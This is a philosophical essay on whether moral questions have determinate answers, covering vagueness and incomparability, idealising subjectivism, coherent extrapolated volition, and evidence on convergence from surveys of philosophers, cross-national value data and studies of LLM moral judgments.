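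Chang concedes that the principle about small changes has exceptions. Suppose we cannot weigh one person's wellbeing against another's, so that an outcome is better only if somebody gains and nobody loses. An outcome with Cara at 10 and Dan at 9 is then incomparable with one that has Cara at 9 and Dan at 10. If Cara rises from 9 to 10 in the second outcome, it becomes better than the first, so a small change has made the two outcomes comparable. Chang therefore limits the principle to cases where we can weigh the relevant considerations against each other.

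This is a large concession, because the restricted principle applies only if we can balance musical against sculptural creativity, and a defender of incomparability may well doubt that we can. Andersson, in *Parity and Comparability*, raises the related worry that the principle may beg the question against incomparability. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the chain relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with", much as a sorites series relies on the vagueness of "heap". Chang's defence is that comparability does not come in degrees and so is not vague, but Elson thinks this defence fails.

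Chang's positive case against vagueness compares two examples. In the first, Jack and Jill must sort Herbert, who is borderline bald, as either "bald" or "not bald". They can each flip a coin, and if the coins land differently, they have nothing to argue about. In the second, they must decide whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo. If Jack says yes and Jill says no, they have a real disagreement, and flipping a coin doesn't resolve it. In her chapter for Andersson and Herlitz, Chang calls what the coin leaves open "resolutional remainder".

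This counts against the view that comparisons are hard only because our words are vague. It counts less against the view that the vagueness is in moral reality itself, since we should then expect a moral question to stay open even after we have made the word precise. Chang replies that stipulation can resolve worldly vagueness too, because we can arbitrarily pick one of several exact worlds as the actual one. But picking a world does not make it actual, and robust realists in particular should reject the idea that it does.

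### Vagueness and the collapsing principle

On Broome's view, it is just vague which career is better, and there is no fourth relation or incomparability. Broome (2009), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, asks whether Salisbury Cathedral is more impressive than Stonehenge and thinks the question has no determinate answer. In many such comparisons, as in Williams's structural cases, it is indeterminate how the factors weigh against each other.

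An example with invented numbers illustrates how this reproduces the puzzle about careers. Suppose the philosopher's freedom is worth between $20,000 and $60,000 a year, every figure in that range is a permissible sharpening, and the lawyer earns $40,000 more. Law is better on sharpenings below $40,000, and philosophy is better on those above. A $1,000 raise for the lawyer changes the verdict only on sharpenings from $40,000 up to $41,000, so neither career is determinately better before or after the raise. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, but step 1 is not determinately true, because one career or the other is better on every sharpening except $40,000.

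Broome proposed the collapsing principle to show that vagueness leaves no room for anything else. Applied to "better", the principle is that if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. The reasoning is that Y then has an advantage over X, which seems enough to make Y better.

To see what the collapsing principle would rule out, we can compare a series of legal careers, ordered by salary, with the same philosophical career. Piggins and Salles (2007) explain Broome's set-up in this way, using candidates of varying quality. The lowest-paid legal careers are worse than philosophy, the highest-paid are better, and the dispute concerns the zone between. If Raz and Chang are right, this zone contains careers that are definitely neither better nor worse than philosophy and definitely not equal to it. Its upper edge is presumably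 blurred, so just above it there will be a legal career for which philosophy is definitely not better, while it is unclear whether law is better. The collapsing principle implies that law is then definitely better, which contradicts the supposition that this was unclear. The zone therefore cannot have a blurred edge and would have to start and stop at exact salaries. Since that is hard to believe, Broome concluded that there is no such zone.

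Carlson (2004) calls the principle dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*. Luke Elson later found a counterexample that Broome accepts. In it, Elson is planning a holiday and prefers any large country to any country that is not large, but size makes no other difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline.

Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, which requires France to be definitely large. Similarly, France is definitely not better than China, but it is unclear whether China is better than France. The principle implies that China is definitely better, so France is definitely not large, which contradicts the first result.

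In his chapter for Andersson and Herlitz, Broome responds that Elson's standard is highly contrived and that the principle may still hold in common cases. Andersson and Herlitz have defended a weaker version, on which Y is definitely *either better than or equal to* X. The holiday example does not refute this version, which still excludes the zone that Raz and Chang want. Broome declines to use the weaker principle because he sees nothing attractive in it except that it gives his conclusion. *Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) provides a formal model in which vagueness and several kinds of incommensurability coexist.

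So Broome's case cannot rest on the collapsing principle. The remaining argument is from economy. Everyone accepts that "better" is somewhat vague, so we should add incomparability or parity only if vagueness leaves something unexplained. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson argues without the collapsing principle that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features. Broome adds that the case for law ought to get stronger as the salary rises through the middle zone. Vagueness gives this result, since each raise puts law ahead on more sharpenings. If all the careers in the zone are just "not better, not worse and not equal", it is less clear what gets stronger. Broome treats this point as suggestive, and it is probably no stronger than that.

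### How wide the gaps are

Even if one of these accounts is right, how much is left open depends on the width of the band within which no option is determinately better. If the philosopher's freedom were worth between $39,500 and $40,500, a raise of $1,000 would settle the choice in favour of law, and few real choices would fall in the band, whereas many would if the range were $20,000 to $60,000. We cannot learn which situation we are in from the small-improvement argument, because the improvement it uses is deliberately small. If $1,000 does not settle the comparison, we learn only that a gap exists and that $1,000 is not enough to get out of it.

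The semantic account on its own suggests that the bands of indeterminacy are thin, at least for words with a threshold. People who speak the same language agree about most cases, and they can narrow the range further by being more careful. The bands would also be thin if, as a realist might think, several equally natural moral properties lie close together. If those properties lie far apart, the band could be wide. For example, the exponents 0 and 1 are equally simple but imply different answers in many cases.

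The worldly account does not settle how wide the range of borderline cases is. In one of Schoenfield's cases, we may not amputate a person's arm to save one life but may do so to save a billion. The borderline cases must fall somewhere between those two numbers, which barely limits how wide the range could be.

Wide bands are most plausible where a comparison involves several factors with no fixed rate of exchange between them, and it matters little here whether Raz, Chang or Broome is right. Even if the collapsing principle were true, it would exclude only a zone of definite incomparability or parity, leaving room for a very wide zone of vagueness. Broome's neutral range, a band of wellbeing levels at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, could be such a zone.

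Slight inexactness in how factors weigh can also have large effects. Suppose the exponent *a* in the toy formula for ranking populations, *n*ᵃ × *w*, can vary only from 0.30 to 0.35. If the small world's members are at level 90 and the large world has 1,000 times as many people, the ranking is open when the large world's wellbeing level is between about 8 and 11.3, a band whose top is 1.4 times its bottom. With a trillion times as many people, the top is about four times the bottom. The band widens because the options differ more in size, even though the range of permissible exponents is the same.

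But Talentlessi is clearly less creative than Mozart, even though sculpture and music are very different, and Chang thinks that a poor enough example of one kind will almost always be worse than a superb example of another. This makes it hard to believe that two kinds of value are incomparable in every case. On any of the three explanations, we should expect clear verdicts at the extremes.

Some people who take moral truth fairly seriously still expect the open region to be very large. A forum comment titled *I’m an anti-realist because I think morality is underdetermined* grants that some moral facts exist, in a comparatively weak sense, but predicts that beyond a few self-evident principles even experts with a superintelligent oracle would not converge. The position is coherent, but a realist who adopts it needs a reason to think that exponents as far apart as 0.1 and 1 are both permissible,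 and, as Dworkin would insist, it is not enough that nobody can rule either of them out. A better reason would be that happiness and number are different goods with no common unit, which is plausible for Ann and Bill's worlds but much less plausible for the difference between 45 seconds and 46.

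## The view that reflection makes the answers

Idealising subjectivism holds that something is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would value it after idealised reflection. A realist could accept the "if", since perhaps everyone with full information would come to value pleasure. But the realist thinks they would value it because it is good. On this view, reflection is at best a way of finding moral answers that already exist.

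In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith called this view something like his best guess, then set out its problems. He gives three examples of its appeal. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing. Denny is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, though he would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it would save. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she did not. It is natural to think that all three could be mistaken about what to value. Idealising subjectivism can explain such mistakes without appealing to values that exist independently of anyone, and it keeps a link between what is good for people and what can move them to act.

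According to a simpler form of subjectivism, whatever you disapprove of is wrong for you. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) objects that this view makes everyone infallible, so nobody has anything to learn from reflection.

If Ann's reflection ends with her valuing total happiness and Bill's ends with him valuing a high quality of life, then the large world is better for Ann and the small world is better for Bill. Each has an answer, so this is a form of relativism rather than indeterminacy. But suppose a third person, Maya, is drawn to both rankings, and her reflection could end with either. Then it may be indeterminate which world is better even for her. Carlsmith's main worry is that most of us are like Maya.

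### Why idealise?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, challenges subjectivists to explain why they appeal to idealised attitudes. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to put a fresh battery in your watch, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, every reading would be right and the battery would not matter. Similarly, if our attitudes make things valuable, it is unclear why we should improve them before relying on them. Subjectivists can reply that idealised attitudes give more plausible results, but this looks like adjusting the theory to fit answers they already had.

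Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies with the example of finding out which flavour of ice cream you like best. You might cleanse your palate between flavours, or vary the order in case the taste of toothpaste spoils the first one. These precautions make sense even if your favourite flavour depends only on what you like, because they show you what each flavour is really like. Similarly, a desire based on false beliefs about an option is, in a sense, a desire for something else. Sobel is defending a theory of wellbeing, though he thinks the reply also works for reasons for action.

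This is a good answer to Enoch, but it justifies only one kind of idealisation. It explains why Alfred should learn what Doggo is and why Denny should imagine the lives he could save. It does not explain why Harriet's wish to be kinder should override her wish to see her colleague suffer, since she may know exactly what the suffering would be like.

People can also know only so much about what their options are like. Sobel argued in earlier work that nobody could get an accurate impression of all their possible first kisses, because after the first few they could no longer experience another as someone who had never been kissed.

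### What full information leaves open

Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" into a slot in its code. If we gave Clippy more information while keeping its goal fixed, the information would only help it make more paperclips. Instead of a coded goal, people have a tangle of desires, intuitions and habits, which idealisation is supposed to turn into a coherent set of values. If facts about the world cannot determine how Maya should weigh happiness against numbers now, as subjectivists who follow David Hume believe, it is hard to see why more facts would.

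A being with full information might also be very unlike the person it came from. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, which compute something that no human concept captures. He says it is a bit like happiness and mentions abstract jazz, but it is probably not conscious. Ordinary Joe could create this world or a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

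Galaxy Joe may see something valuable that his earlier self cannot, or he may have gone badly wrong. A realist can say that this depends on whether the light patterns are in fact valuable, but for the subjectivist their value depends on which idealised self has authority, which is the original question. Carlsmith adds that few people deciding whether to put down a dog would consult a galaxy-sized mind that had grown out of the dog's, and asks what makes the human case different.

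The order in which people learn things could matter as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Maya starts with an exponent of 0.5 in the toy formula for ranking populations. One book raises the exponent by 0.3 for readers who are at 0.5 or above, and a second lowers it by 0.3 for readers who are at 0.5 or below. Neither book affects anyone else. Maya ends at 0.8 if she reads the first book and then the second, and at 0.2 if she reads them in the opposite order. Since 0.8 favours the large world and 0.2 favours the small one, the reading order alone determines which world she ranks higher.

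One might call this a reasoning error, which idealised reflection should exclude. Maya could perhaps guard against it by considering both books together. But someone has to decide how she should combine them, and different methods could give different results. In arithmetic, we could prefer the method that usually gets the sum right, but idealising subjectivists have no independent answers to test a method against.

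Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns altruists into egoists. You might reasonably call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterward you would think it had helped you see the truth.

### Choosing how to reflect

One response is to let people choose their own method of reflection. If Maya trusts vivid imagination more than simple theories, her idealised self should too. Carlsmith raises three problems for this, the first being that people have conflicts about methods as well as values. Maya may trust imagination on some days and theory on others. Asking her to choose between them by the best method is like asking a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote on them by the best rule.

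He also asks why attitudes about method should have so much authority. Harriet's wish to be rid of her cruelty is a desire about a desire, but it is still only a desire, so the subjectivist needs a reason to give it priority. Finally, if people's present views about method cannot be wrong, then people are infallible about method, even though idealisation was meant to remove infallibility. Someone might endorse a method that preserves his current prejudices and never lets him learn the facts.

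If we reject that method because he would not endorse it if he were better informed, we are using his idealised attitudes to choose the method, but we need a method to find out what those attitudes are. We could instead require only that anyone who went through a method would endorse it afterwards, but this is far too easy to satisfy. A thorough enough brainwashing could turn you into someone who cares only about paperclips and endorses the brainwashing.

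Adding more checks does not obviously help. If we define your values as what ten copies of you would want after thinking for a thousand years, we can ask why not a hundred copies or a million years. Carlsmith grants that the result might eventually stop changing as we add copies and years, but nothing in idealising subjectivism guarantees that it will.

### Street's constructivism

Sharon Street's constructivism avoids some of these problems because it does not begin with an imaginary adviser. *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (Schwartz and Velasco, 2018) describes her central idea as a practical point of view and what follows from it. Anyone who takes some things to be better than others, or to count as reasons, has such a point of view. On this view, a person has reason to do whatever follows from her own judgements about reasons, together with the non-moral facts.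 If she judges that she must get to Rome immediately, and flying is the only way, she has a reason to fly even if she has never heard of planes.

On this view, people with different starting points can have different reasons without any of them making a mistake. Street accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula could have good reason to torture people for fun. But coherence may be harder to achieve than it looks. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who does not care about agony on future Tuesdays. Street points out that if he starts to care when Tuesday comes, his earlier and later selves are in conflict.

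When a person's judgements conflict, Street gives priority to the one that is more deeply the person's own. Someone may judge that she should eat a bowl of chilli and also that she should live a long life. If the chilli contains nuts and she is allergic to them, the second judgement takes priority because it supports, and is supported by, many more of her other judgements.

*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a conflict that this rule cannot resolve. You judge that you ought to have the soup for lunch rather than the salad, and also that you ought to have the salad rather than the soup. You are fully aware that you cannot have both, and you hold neither judgement deeply. On Street's view, judgements in such direct conflict are not genuine judgements, so neither creates a reason. But the soup and the salad are both tasty and filling, so it is odd to say that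 you have no reason to eat either.

If you also judge that you ought to have lunch, and these are the only two dishes, Street can still say that you have a reason to have one or the other. That seems close to the right result for a choice with no determinate answer, but it leaves out that each dish has something in its favour. One could say that you have a reason to do anything sufficient to achieve your aim, but *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* points out that this principle also implies you have a reason to cure your hunger by killing yourself.

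Lunch is unimportant, and few people make contradictory judgements about it. Maya's case is more troubling for Street because both of Maya's judgements are deeply held. Her concern for total happiness is connected with her views about saving lives, and her concern for quality with her views about what makes a life worth having. If the two sets of views are equally central, the rule that settled the chilli case doesn't settle hers either.

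### Several idealised selves

Carlsmith thinks subjectivists can tolerate a lot of indeterminacy. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly who counts as bald. Likewise, an action would be a mistake for Carlsmith if none of his plausible idealised selves would want to do it, however much they disagree about other things. Probably few of his possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible or torture cats.

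Each plausible idealised self is in effect a sharpening of the person's values. Maya's idealised selves could disagree about which of the original two worlds is better and still all prefer the large one if its people were much happier. This model depends on a way to tell which selves are plausible, and the brainwashed lover of paperclips shows that we cannot include every self that approves of itself.

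Carlsmith sometimes relies on the weaker idea that most idealised selves may agree even when a few do not. This idea applies to more questions but is harder to justify. To say that most of Maya's selves favour the large world, we would need a way to count them, and if reflection can run in endlessly many ways, there may be no natural way to count.

Carlsmith's own conclusion is closer to existentialism than to realism. He thinks that some of the choices people make about their values create those values, and cannot be attempts to match an existing standard. When a friend worried that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith replied that the friend would be free to reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is just one more fact that he has to decide how to respond to.

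This complicates step 2 of the argument about residual choices. If Carlsmith is right, people have to make such choices throughout reflection, not only at the end, for instance when they decide whether to read the novel or which copies of themselves to trust. Some of what looks like the result of reflection would then come from those earlier decisions.

Lukas Gloor develops this point by distinguishing two kinds of reflection strategy. People with a *conservative* strategy protect some of their present convictions from change. People with an *open-minded* strategy try to learn as much as they can before forming convictions. Most people fall between these extremes, and the same person may be conservative about whether to be altruistic but open-minded about population ethics.

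Someone following an open-minded strategy must eventually form convictions, or their reflection will never produce an answer. A realist can say that the time to form them is when you can see which view is correct. Gloor, who rejects realism, thinks there is often no such moment, and so no ideal time to stop reflecting. He thinks people with more information and cleverer advisers would still have to make the same kind of judgement calls. A person may end up with what he calls under-defined values, meaning that nothing about her beliefs and psychology picks out one set of values as hers. Gloor thinks this is a problem only if she would have reflected differently had she realised it could happen.

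Gloor's distinction also suggests why asking people to reflect more might not lead them to agree. If Ann protects her concern for total happiness and Bill protects his concern for quality, each can reflect indefinitely without moving towards the other's view. An open-minded strategy would remove this obstacle, but it would also expose them to the order effects that could lead Maya to either conclusion.

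### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known plan for acting on idealised wishes comes from AI research. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin by working out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is actually in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B.

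Yudkowsky expected many cases to be less clear than Fred's, and he introduced three terms for what can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability in a person's extrapolated wish, as when you have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't get it. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. Maya's exponent has spread, because it depends on which book she reads first. If she would regret creating either world, her wishes are also muddled. Galaxy Joe's wishes are very distant from Joe's.

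The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and have little spread or muddle. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, so this is not majority voting. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where humanity's future wishes are unpredictable, it should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

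Yudkowsky noted in the essay that it had become obsolete within two days. He had come to think that the rules about agreement might belong in the society people eventually chose rather than in the AI's starting instructions, because a built-in requirement to compromise would be hard to remove. But he did not expect reflection to reveal a single grand theory of morality, and thought people would have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". It also did not trouble him that different starting instructions might lead to different stable results, as long as each was a nice place to live.

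Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, says that if people's extrapolated wishes agree that an AI should not turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the first and leave the toppings alone. If their wishes seem to agree on nothing, the programmers have probably chosen a silly way of extrapolating them. That is reasonable when a method finds no agreement even about being turned into paperclips. But if programmers kept discarding methods until one produced agreement, the agreement would be weak evidence that reflection brings people together. Arbital itself warns against making a dozen attempts, because the last would probably be the one whose flaws were best hidden.

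Leaving people to choose works well for pizza, where each person can have a different topping, but less well when everyone shares the result. If Ann and Bill's extrapolated wishes disagree and the AI waits, the large world does not exist in the meantime, which suits Bill better than Ann. The opportunity to create it may also pass while the AI waits. Arbital discusses a smaller conflict of this kind, in which two people want juice and you can bring only one sort. If there is no sort they both like, you should toss a coin to decide who gets their preference, then bring a juice that person likes and the other can tolerate. The coin toss helps because it is fair, even though it can't show which juice is better.

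### Free parameters

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's essay on convergence that, without objective moral facts, much of this disagreement would survive reflection. They imagine two people who both accept classical utilitarianism after reflection. On this view, the best outcome is the one with the most happiness minus suffering. These two people agree about far more than most people do, but to agree on what the best future would look like, they also need to agree on which experiences are best and which brains or other physical structures produce happiness most efficiently.

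The first of these questions is at least partly empirical. The second is harder, because future technology could make possible a vast range of experiences that nobody has had. One hedonist might end up valuing intense, undifferentiated bliss while the other values something closer to joyful understanding. If experiences have no objective quality that shows how good they are, neither hedonist is mistaken. Shared human preferences might rule out agony, but Moorhouse and MacAskill compare expecting such preferences to lead both hedonists to the same ideal experience to expecting two people to pick the same needle from an astronomically large haystack.

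Hedonism has relatively few free parameters. Non-hedonists also have to decide what else makes a life go well, whether anything matters apart from wellbeing, and how to trade one good against another. If some goods have diminishing value, they need to know how quickly that value diminishes. The method of reflection also has free parameters, including how far people are willing to move from their initial views.

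Small chances of disagreement add up across many parameters. Suppose, for illustration, that two people have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on any one parameter after reflection, and that the parameters are independent. They would have about a 35 per cent chance of agreeing on all of ten parameters, and about a 0.5 per cent chance of agreeing on all of fifty. Real parameters are unlikely to be independent, because whatever leads two people to agree on one may lead them to agree on others. Many disagreements may also be too small to change a decision. So complete agreement looks unlikely, but we cannot infer from this how often two people would choose differently.

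Present agreement is weak evidence against this view. People with very different theories of wellbeing all favour health, because health is useful for almost anything. Forethought expects their preferences to diverge once technology lets them pursue their ultimate aims more directly. In the same way, two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot must still be close together, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles.

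Moral realism would make agreement in belief more likely, since there would be a moral truth for everyone to discover. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people might still not agree in how they act. If the moral truth does not depend on what people want, it could be far from anything they want. Externalists think that you can sincerely believe you ought to do something and feel no motivation to do it. If they are right, Ann and Bill could both come to believe that the large world is better, and Bill could still want to create the small one.

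Internalists hold that moral beliefs do motivate. On their view, Bill could avoid the motivation by refusing to learn the truth, much as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. Idealised reflection rules this out because it requires full information. But if externalists are right that moral beliefs need not motivate, a choice could remain open after perfect reflection even if the moral question had an answer and everyone knew it.

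### What could pull reflection together

The argument from free parameters assumes that nothing pulls different people's reflection in the same direction, but human psychology might. Street holds that the reasons people share depend on contingent similarities in their starting points, and those similarities may go deeper than people's stated opinions suggest. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, uses Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator to build an idealised standpoint from features of human psychology.

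In Smith's account, we learn to see ourselves through the eyes of others who judge us. But we want to deserve praise as well as receive it, and we notice that the people around us are sometimes biased or misinformed. So we imagine a spectator who is neither. At first this spectator applies the standards of our own society fairly. Ben-Moshe argues that the spectator can, at a second stage, represent any human being and judge those standards too. A slaveholder who is fair only to other slaveholders has no good reason to stop at the first stage. This account gives a partial answer to Enoch, because the idealisation starts from something people already want.

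The account supports agreement on slavery and genocide but allows variation elsewhere. Smith observed that a level of politeness admired in Russia would seem rude at the French court, and he thought each nation's manners generally suited its situation. An impartial spectator would also tell Ann and Bill to give everyone's interests equal weight, but they may already be doing so. They disagree about how the number of people should count, and impartiality between people does not obviously settle that disagreement.

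The other possible source of agreement is the nature of experience. Perhaps goodness is a property of some experiences, and anyone who has such an experience is inclined to believe that it is good. The two hedonists could then try each other's favourite experiences to see whether they are good. Agreement could also extend beyond humans, because aliens and AI systems that had the same experiences would be inclined to believe the same thing. Forethought thinks that the idea has some merit, and that something in the world itself is more likely to produce agreement than a shared human nature is, but advises against being confident in the idea.

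This idea faces two difficulties even if it is true. The best experiences may be so alien that nobody could have them and remain the same kind of being, just as a bat could not find out what it is like to be human and remain a bat. Sobel's problem about first kisses also arises, because one experience can change what the next is like. Someone who tried bliss before understanding might compare them differently from someone who tried understanding first.

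The idea also applies more easily to the quality of an experience than to the number of people who have it. Maya could live for a while at level 90 and then at level 10, and learn firsthand how good each is. But no experience includes ten billion separate lives. Even if she learned that one level is nine times as good as the other, she would still have to decide how much it matters that a thousand times as many people live at the lower one.

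## Evidence on whether reflection brings people together

Nobody has ever reflected with full information and unlimited time. To guess where such reflection would lead, we have to look at cases that fall far short of it: people who have thought about moral questions more than most, populations whose values have changed, and AI models.

### Professional philosophers

If careful thought led people to the same moral views, we might expect some sign of it among philosophers. David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers survey in 2009 and again in 2020. In 2009, 931 philosophers answered 30 questions. In 2020, 1,785 philosophers, 23 per cent of those invited, answered between 50 and 100.

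The philosophers surveyed in 2020 largely agreed on some practical questions. Eighty-two per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that abortion in the first three months is ordinarily permissible, and 75 per cent thought capital punishment impermissible. They agreed much less about theory. Thirty-seven per cent favoured virtue ethics, 32 per cent deontology (which centres on duties and rights) and 31 per cent consequentialism, with some choosing more than one. On wellbeing, 53 per cent favoured an objective list theory, which holds that some things are good for you whether or not you want or enjoy them. Another 19 per cent favoured desire satisfaction, and 13 per cent hedonism.

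They were also divided about minds. Asked what would happen if a digital emulation replaced your brain, 54 per cent thought you would die and 27 per cent thought you would survive. Almost everyone accepted that some adult humans are conscious, and 89 per cent said the same of cats, but the figure fell to 65 per cent for fish, 35 per cent for flies and 24 per cent for worms. For future AI systems, 39 per cent accepted that some would be conscious and 27 per cent rejected this. Part of this disagreement is factual, so better science might reduce it.

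The questions on wellbeing, uploading and conscious beings were new in 2020, so we cannot tell whether opinion on them is converging. The nearest older question is about a teletransporter that destroys your body and builds a copy from new matter. In both years, 36 per cent of respondents in comparable departments thought you would survive. Support for deontology alone fell from 26 to 23 per cent and support for consequentialism alone from 24 to 21, while support for virtue ethics stayed at 18. Some of that fall may be due to the 2020 questionnaire, which made it easier to endorse several answers. Among people who took part both times, support for most views shifted by less than two percentage points.

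These figures give little support to the idea that philosophers are converging on one moral theory, though eleven years is a short time in philosophy. They may not expect to converge, since 70 per cent thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

Looking only at specialists does not solve the problem. In 2020, 78 per cent of philosophers of religion who gave a definite answer were theists, against 17 per cent of other philosophers. The specialists may have found better arguments, but it seems at least as likely that believers are drawn to the field. The same doubt would apply if most population ethicists agreed with Ann.

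### Order effects

Some disagreement among philosophers comes from influences they would call irrelevant. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which people read moral dilemmas affected philosophers' verdicts as much as other academics'. They then looked for conditions that would weaken the effect. For their 2015 paper, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants were in a reflection group, where they were asked to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

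Each participant read two trolley problems. In Switch, you can save five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person. In Push, you can save the five only by pushing a hiker into its path. When Switch came first, 24 per cent of participants gave the two actions the same moral rating, compared with 45 per cent when Push came first.

Neither philosophical training nor the instruction to reflect detectably reduced the order effect. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or said they already had a stable opinion, did no better. Among 99 professors who specialised in ethics, the share giving equal ratings rose from 26 to 56 per cent when Switch came second. (Some of them read a version with a trapdoor in place of the push.)

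How the options were described affected choices even more than order did. Participants chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the risky response when the options stated how many people would die, compared with 32 per cent when equivalent options stated how many would be saved.

The evidence about general principles is weaker. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the 2012 experiment, 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed it after one order of the cases and 46 per cent after the other. In 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, so the order effect did not reappear.

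The reflection group typically spent 98 seconds on the first trolley problem, twice as long as the others but still not long. Nobody gave them new arguments or showed them that order was affecting their answers. Idealised reflection would also exclude any influence that people recognise as an error. These experiments give us reason to distrust philosophers' immediate verdicts, but little evidence about where longer reflection would lead. They also weaken one argument for moral indeterminacy, because disagreement caused by question order isn't evidence that the questions lack answers. But if people build their theories on such verdicts, an early accident could affect their eventual views, as Maya's reading order did.

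Order effects this strong may also be unusual. The 2020 PhilPapers survey found a clear effect in two similar trolley cases. Of the philosophers who would not push a man off a footbridge, 67 per cent would divert the trolley if they had answered the footbridge question first, compared with 84 per cent if they answered it second. But tests on nine other pairs of related questions found no reliable effect.

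### Changing values across countries

The World Values Survey has collected data on people's values around the world since 1981. Its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) offers an optimistic reading, on which humanity is "in the middle of an emancipatory moral progression". As people become richer, better educated and longer-lived, their descendants become more secular and put more weight on self-expression. *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on cultural differences, similarly reports that emancipative values, which favour individual freedom over obedience, have risen in almost every nation sampled.

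The same survey data also show countries moving apart. Forty questions about values appeared in all seven waves of interviews between 1981 and 2022, and national averages across 76 countries diverged on 27 of them. The spread between countries in how justifiable people consider homosexuality grew by 141 per cent.

Countries' moral views can change in the same direction and still grow further apart if they change at different speeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, Canadians' average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 in 2000 to 0.74 around 2020. In Hong Kong it rose from 0.29 to 0.44, so the gap between the two places grew by half. On other questions, countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who thought obedience an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 per cent.

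The result also depends on which countries and values we look at. *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?* compares 18 countries in the 1990s and the early 2010s, with about 30,000 respondents each time. It reports a general shift towards the traits of rich Western countries, and convergence in the qualities that parents want their children to have. Across the larger set of 76 countries, neighbours became more alike even as the world overall diverged, though the divergence has slowed in recent survey waves. If countries were reaching the same values at different times, the gaps should eventually close, but the data do not yet show whether they will.

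None of this is close to idealised reflection, because people's values change with wealth, migration and politics as well as with argument. Education might seem a better stand-in for reflection, and it predicts some similarity. White and Muthukrishna's *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* (2026) studied 268,992 people in 95 countries. More educated people had values closer to those of Western countries, but not to those of China, Russia or India. Income did not predict similarity to Western countries.

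A believer in moral progress could explain the similar values of educated people by saying that they have thought more and so come nearer to the truth. Muthukrishna's explanation is that schools pass those values on. In LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026), he calls schooling "one of the most powerful systems of cultural transmission ever invented" and notes that school systems everywhere bear the marks of their Western origins. To separate the two explanations, we would want to know whether people who study equally hard in schools with very different traditions also come to agree.

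Experiments on deliberation among citizens are closer to reflection, because participants hear reasons and can respond to them. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie assembled small groups in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards, members of a group agreed more with one another, but the Boulder and Colorado Springs groups were further apart in their views.

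Deliberative polls, which James Fishkin developed, instead mix people with different opinions and give them balanced briefings and access to experts. Christian List, Fishkin and their colleagues found that participants often came closer to agreeing about what was at issue. More of them arranged the options along the same line from one extreme to the other, even if they still preferred different points on it. Ann and Bill might similarly agree that the answer depends only on how much numbers count and still choose different exponents. But deliberative polls last a few days at most, and usually concern policies on which people disagree about facts as well as values.

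### AI models

AI models can reason for much longer than a panel of citizens, and researchers can run the same model many times from different starting points. But most tests so far have involved short answers to familiar dilemmas. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) describes the models' ethical reasoning as broadly convergent. The models often added that moral dilemmas have no universally accepted solution, but they usually defended the choices they made.

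*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tests more directly whether reasoning increases agreement. Five leading models from different makers judged 100 scenarios with their reasoning mode off and then on. With it off, all five gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. Among the 21 disputed scenarios, reasoning increased agreement on 10, reduced it on 4 and made no difference on 7.

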